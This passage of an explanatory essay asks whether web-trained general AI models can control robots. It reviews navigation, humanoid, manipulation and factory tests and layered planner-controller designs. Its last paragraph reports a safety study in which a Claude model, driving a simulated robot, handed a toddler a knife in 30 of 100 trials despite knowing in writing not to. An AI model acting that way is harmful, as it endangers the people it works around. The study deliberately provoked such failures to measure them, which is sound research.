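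The main question asks about internet data, but Xu's own results come from people who wore cameras for the purpose, with software tracking their hands. EgoWAM's 3D flow also relied on motion sensors in the glasses to subtract head movement. Li and colleagues tested whether software could replace those sensors by estimating the movement from ordinary video alone. It recovered the head's rotation fairly well, with an error of 1.9 degrees over a second, but its error for the change in position was 1.8 centimetres, when the head had moved only 2.5 centimetres.

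## Can general models trained on web data control a body?

The robots that learned from human video had all learned from robot data as well. A stricter test of web data is to have a general model, the kind people use for writing and coding, control a robot without first training it to do so. If the fourth step of the argument from embodiment is right, the model should do badly, because it has only general descriptions of the world to work from.

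Brooks dismisses the idea. *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*, a forum post, reproduces his complaint that language models are new and that nobody has deployed them at scale. He adds that "language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way". But today's language models also take in images, and some have done surprisingly well with robots. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Anthropic's Claude planned a route for a Mars rover and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon taught a humanoid robot to play cornhole, a beanbag-throwing game.

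### Looking for a penguin

In November 2025 Spinelli and Martins connected OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to a small robot with two driven wheels and a forward-facing camera. At each step the model received one still picture, wrote a few sentences of reasoning and gave one command, either to drive forward or in reverse for a given number of seconds or to turn by a given number of degrees. The robot carried out the command, stopped and took another picture. The model also had access to all earlier pictures and its own earlier reasoning.

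The robot started facing a wall and had to find a toy penguin and touch it. It succeeded in four of five trials. In the other, it got stuck against a table leg, which it had no sensor to feel. Knocking the penguin over was harder. In five trials, the robot succeeded twice, reached the penguin once without toppling it, and failed to find it twice.

GPT-5.1 tended to drive first and correct its direction afterwards, so the robot approached the penguin in a spiral. A person would turn the robot until the penguin was straight ahead and then drive. Suppose the penguin is a metre away and 20 degrees to the left. Driving 40 centimetres straight ahead puts it 32 degrees to the left. Turning 10 degrees towards it then leaves it at 22 degrees, so the robot is closer but no better lined up than before. Keeping the penguin in the middle of the picture would have avoided the spiral, and it doesn't require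 knowing the distance.

Spinelli and Martins were more impressed by what the model did when it couldn't see the penguin. After the robot moved forward 60 centimetres, the penguin dropped out of the picture. The model inferred that it was now to the left and turned the robot 25 degrees that way, which brought the penguin back into view. In another trial, after the robot rammed the penguin, the model had it reverse to check the result. The toy was still standing, so the model had the robot ram it again. Spinelli and Martins conclude that GPT-5.1 shows signs of "world-model-like behavior", and that this challenges the view that such intelligence requires a body.

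The evidence for a world model is thin. A robot that always turned towards the side where it last saw its target would also have found the penguin, without predicting anything. Later in the same run, the penguin disappeared again. The model turned too little, then headed for a different penguin in the background on the other side. Spinelli and Martins acknowledge that the model may not have noticed the second penguin in the earlier, blurrier picture. A better test would be to ask the model before each move where the penguin will be in the next picture. Still, a model that had never controlled this robot found and touched a toy in four out of five trials, which is more than you would expect from a strict reading of the argument from embodiment.

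### Ten tasks for a humanoid

A year later the models had a much harder body to control. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models ran inside coding-agent software, which let them write and run programs to control the robot. There were ten tasks:

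| Kind of skill | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Work out an answer, then carry it out | Play a given melody on a toy piano; play a checkmate on a chessboard; add a number on an abacus |
| Pick up and place | Carry a box to a shelf; put a dish in a dishwasher rack; put all the laundry from a chair into a washing machine |
| Assemble and use tools | Fit a part onto a cart that a conveyor brings; pour water through a coffee dripper; water every potted plant |
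| Move about | Walk to a goal |

Each model first had five practice episodes per task, each in a new scene. It could keep only the files it wrote, such as notes and code, so it had to write down anything it learned about the body. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts, starting each one from a fresh copy of those files.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit, they scored 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7 out of 100. Every model walked to the goal in every episode without moving a package, and most played the whole melody in most episodes. Astra succeeded in every episode of the walking, piano, abacus and conveyor tasks, and in 21 of 60 episodes of the other six.

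Some tasks were too hard for all the models. Together, they put five dishes in the rack in 90 episodes, and they put no laundry in the washing machine.

Proponents of embodiment could have predicted much of this. Piano keys and abacus beads move along fixed paths, so a program that has located the instrument can calculate where the fingers should go. But laundry changes shape whenever a hand touches it, and the next movement depends on how it changed. The conveyor task fits the prediction less well, because the part had to sit fully in place on the cart, and Astra succeeded in all ten attempts.

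A walking robot also needs corrections many times a second to stay upright. Language models don't produce answers that fast, so a separate program almost certainly kept this robot balanced. The test measures what a general model can do when other software controls the joints, which is how engineers would use it.

### Against policies trained on robots

General models now beat some systems that learned from robot data. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model in the humanoid test, on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. With no training for the tasks, the model used camera images to set target positions for the gripper and adjusted them based on the result.

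| System | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.5 |
| DM0.5 | 19.3 |
| GalaxeaVLA G0.5 | 14.9 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 13.9 |
| OpenWAM-α | 11.9 |
| π0.5 | 6.9 |

Astra's narrow lead is some evidence against the view that robot data is what such a model is missing, since every other system in the table had some. But Astra failed more than three-quarters of the time, and a narrow lead on tasks that these systems mostly fail may not carry over to tasks they can do.

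新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports on RoboColiseum, another simulated test, in which four general models used the same control software. The general models did far better than specialist robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than a specialist policy called Paimon at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring.

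One failure there involved a missing affordance. A model recognised a pot but gripped it too awkwardly to carry it properly. When it was also instructed to grasp the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands. The web has plenty of text about pot handles, and the model could evidently find and reach for them. It lacked the step from seeing a pot to reaching for the handles, which Gibson thought an animal gets directly from how the object looks. The failure resembles the car-wash problems, in which models had the relevant fact and didn't use it.

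### A slow planner and a fast controller

Engineers often avoid using a general model to move the hand. Many humanoids use two models, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains. The first draws up a plan, and the second, a VLA, turns it into low-level commands. Google DeepMind (2025) described an early version for jobs like sorting objects according to rules that the robot has to look up. The planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, could search the web for the rules, determine where each object went and estimate its own progress. It then sent the VLA instructions for each step in ordinary language.

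Qin and colleagues call such systems agentic robots. The general model chooses among the robot's skills, looks at the result and revises its choice. After the robot pulls on a drawer, for instance, the model can use a new picture to decide whether to reach inside or pull again. VLAs and world-action models serve as skills it can use. Qin and colleagues argue that VLAs can't reliably keep track of a long task or recover from failures by themselves.

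Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that earlier language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. Before GPT-6 Astra, the team wrote that frontier models couldn't control a humanoid without a pretrained policy.

In this arrangement, the fast layer contains the sensorimotor shortcuts, which mostly come from sources other than the web. The walking robots described earlier learned theirs by trial and error in a simulator. Shortcuts for hands usually come from demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the test's creator describes how a person steers a robot through a task hundreds of times before a model trains on the recordings. He had expected putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter to require a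 sense of force. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only vision, and he admits he "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do. This counts against the strongest version of Brooks's argument about touch, though the demonstrations came from the robots' own arms.

A general model can also write the fast layer itself. The steady-climb rule, for example, would make a very short program. Once running, the program can react as fast as the camera supplies pictures, without further input from the model. People have published Chapman's rule, Lee's tau and many control methods, so the web does contain sensorimotor shortcuts as descriptions that a model can turn into code, but only where somebody has worked out the rule. Nobody has written down a formula for getting a sock out of a tangle of sheets, which may be part of why the models could play the piano but couldn't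 load the washing machine.

The weak point of the layered design is communication between the layers. If the planner sends the words "pick up the cup gently", the controller has to convert "gently" into newtons. The planner also needs information back from the controller. The RoboColiseum study removed the feedback that told the general model how far a movement had missed its target. Success at following instructions fell only from 90 to 80 per cent, but the model needed an average of 35.6 planning decisions instead of 16.7, and 58 minutes instead of 32. Removing the model's record of earlier steps did more damage. With that record, it put blocks into a box in all four layouts tested, but without it, it succeeded in only two. In both failures, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement.

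### Metal brackets at Mercedes-Benz

Google DeepMind's newest system uses the layered design in factories. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced it on 10 November as the company's most capable VLA. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids moved loose metal brackets from bins to designated containers on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. An embodied-reasoning model from the Gemini family managed the workflow, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The robots succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

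A 96 per cent success rate is impressive for a humanoid on a real line, but it is hard to interpret. Google hasn't disclosed the number of attempts, how long each took or the pace of the line, as Song Ziqiao (2026) notes in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, their true success rate could be as low as about 80 per cent. It also matters what counts as one attempt. If 96 per cent is the rate for a single bracket and a container needs ten, about a third of the containers will have at least one failure.

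The robot was also trained very differently from a web-trained model. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, told reporters that performance rose markedly after a few weeks of further training and dropped only slightly when the robots moved to the real production line. Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot* reports that the company trained the previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, using people steering robots, example videos and simulations. It adds that AI models can't yet perform a wide range of complex tasks without specific training. So the brackets are evidence that a robot built partly on web data can do useful work after it has learned from robots, which few people in the embodied camp would deny.

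Google also tested the new model on more than 200 other tasks, and 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives some of the results. Success at closing the lid of a toolbox rose from 0 to 93 per cent, at taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table from 29 to 75, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0 to 52. These figures compare whole systems, so they can't show whether the gains came from a better underlying general model, more robot data or something else.

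### What do descriptions cost?

The fourth step of the argument from embodiment is that robots built on web-trained models act through general descriptions, which makes them slower, less robust or less dexterous. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) comes closest to testing whether they do act through such descriptions. Toropov compared several ways of controlling a real two-armed robot. When GPT-6 Astra worked directly from camera images, it succeeded 90 per cent of the time at a test of choosing the right object, against 30 per cent for conventional control software. When it instead read text descriptions and picked from a menu of ready-made movements, it succeeded 25 per cent of the time on an easier test.

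The comparison is rough. Toropov's employer, Toloka, sells services to AI developers, the set-ups were fixed, and a short list of movements would limit any controller. But if the result is right, turning pictures into a description before choosing movements does hurt performance, as supporters of embodiment argue, and a web-trained model can skip that step. The same model did well once it could go directly from pictures to movements.

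The most obvious drawback is speed, since half an hour for a simulated task is far too slow for a kitchen. Each of Toropov's episodes also cost about 5 dollars. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Phillip Isola of MIT lists the long delay between commands and doubts about reliability as main limitations of letting language-model agents drive robots, though he suspects both can be overcome. A fast controller removes most of the delay from movements but not from decisions, so a robot may keep its grip on a slipping cup and still take too long to notice that somebody has moved the table.

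Dexterity is improving quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that evaluates robot policies, combines results from many benchmarks and ranks general language models first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot system. On precision tasks, the leader's odds of success rose 21-fold in three months, after a year without measurable progress. The company also reports that robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. The models' failures with dishes and laundry therefore show what they couldn't do in November 2026, but they aren't good evidence of a permanent limit on web-trained models.

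A successful demonstration doesn't reveal why the robot succeeded. The Mercedes-Benz trial had no comparison robot that learned the same job without any web training. Even GPT-6.2 Astra learned from more than web data. Developers also train such models by trial and error on coding and other computer tasks, and outsiders can't check whether any of those tasks involved simulated bodies. Demonstrations also tend to take place where things go as planned. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, however, deliberately provoked failures, so its figures aren't estimates of how often they would happen in a home.

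Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five recent Claude models on six everyday situations, first with written questions and then by having them control a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved safely in writing, but often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Its written answers show that it knew not to, so the knowledge it had gained from text failed to guide what the robot did.
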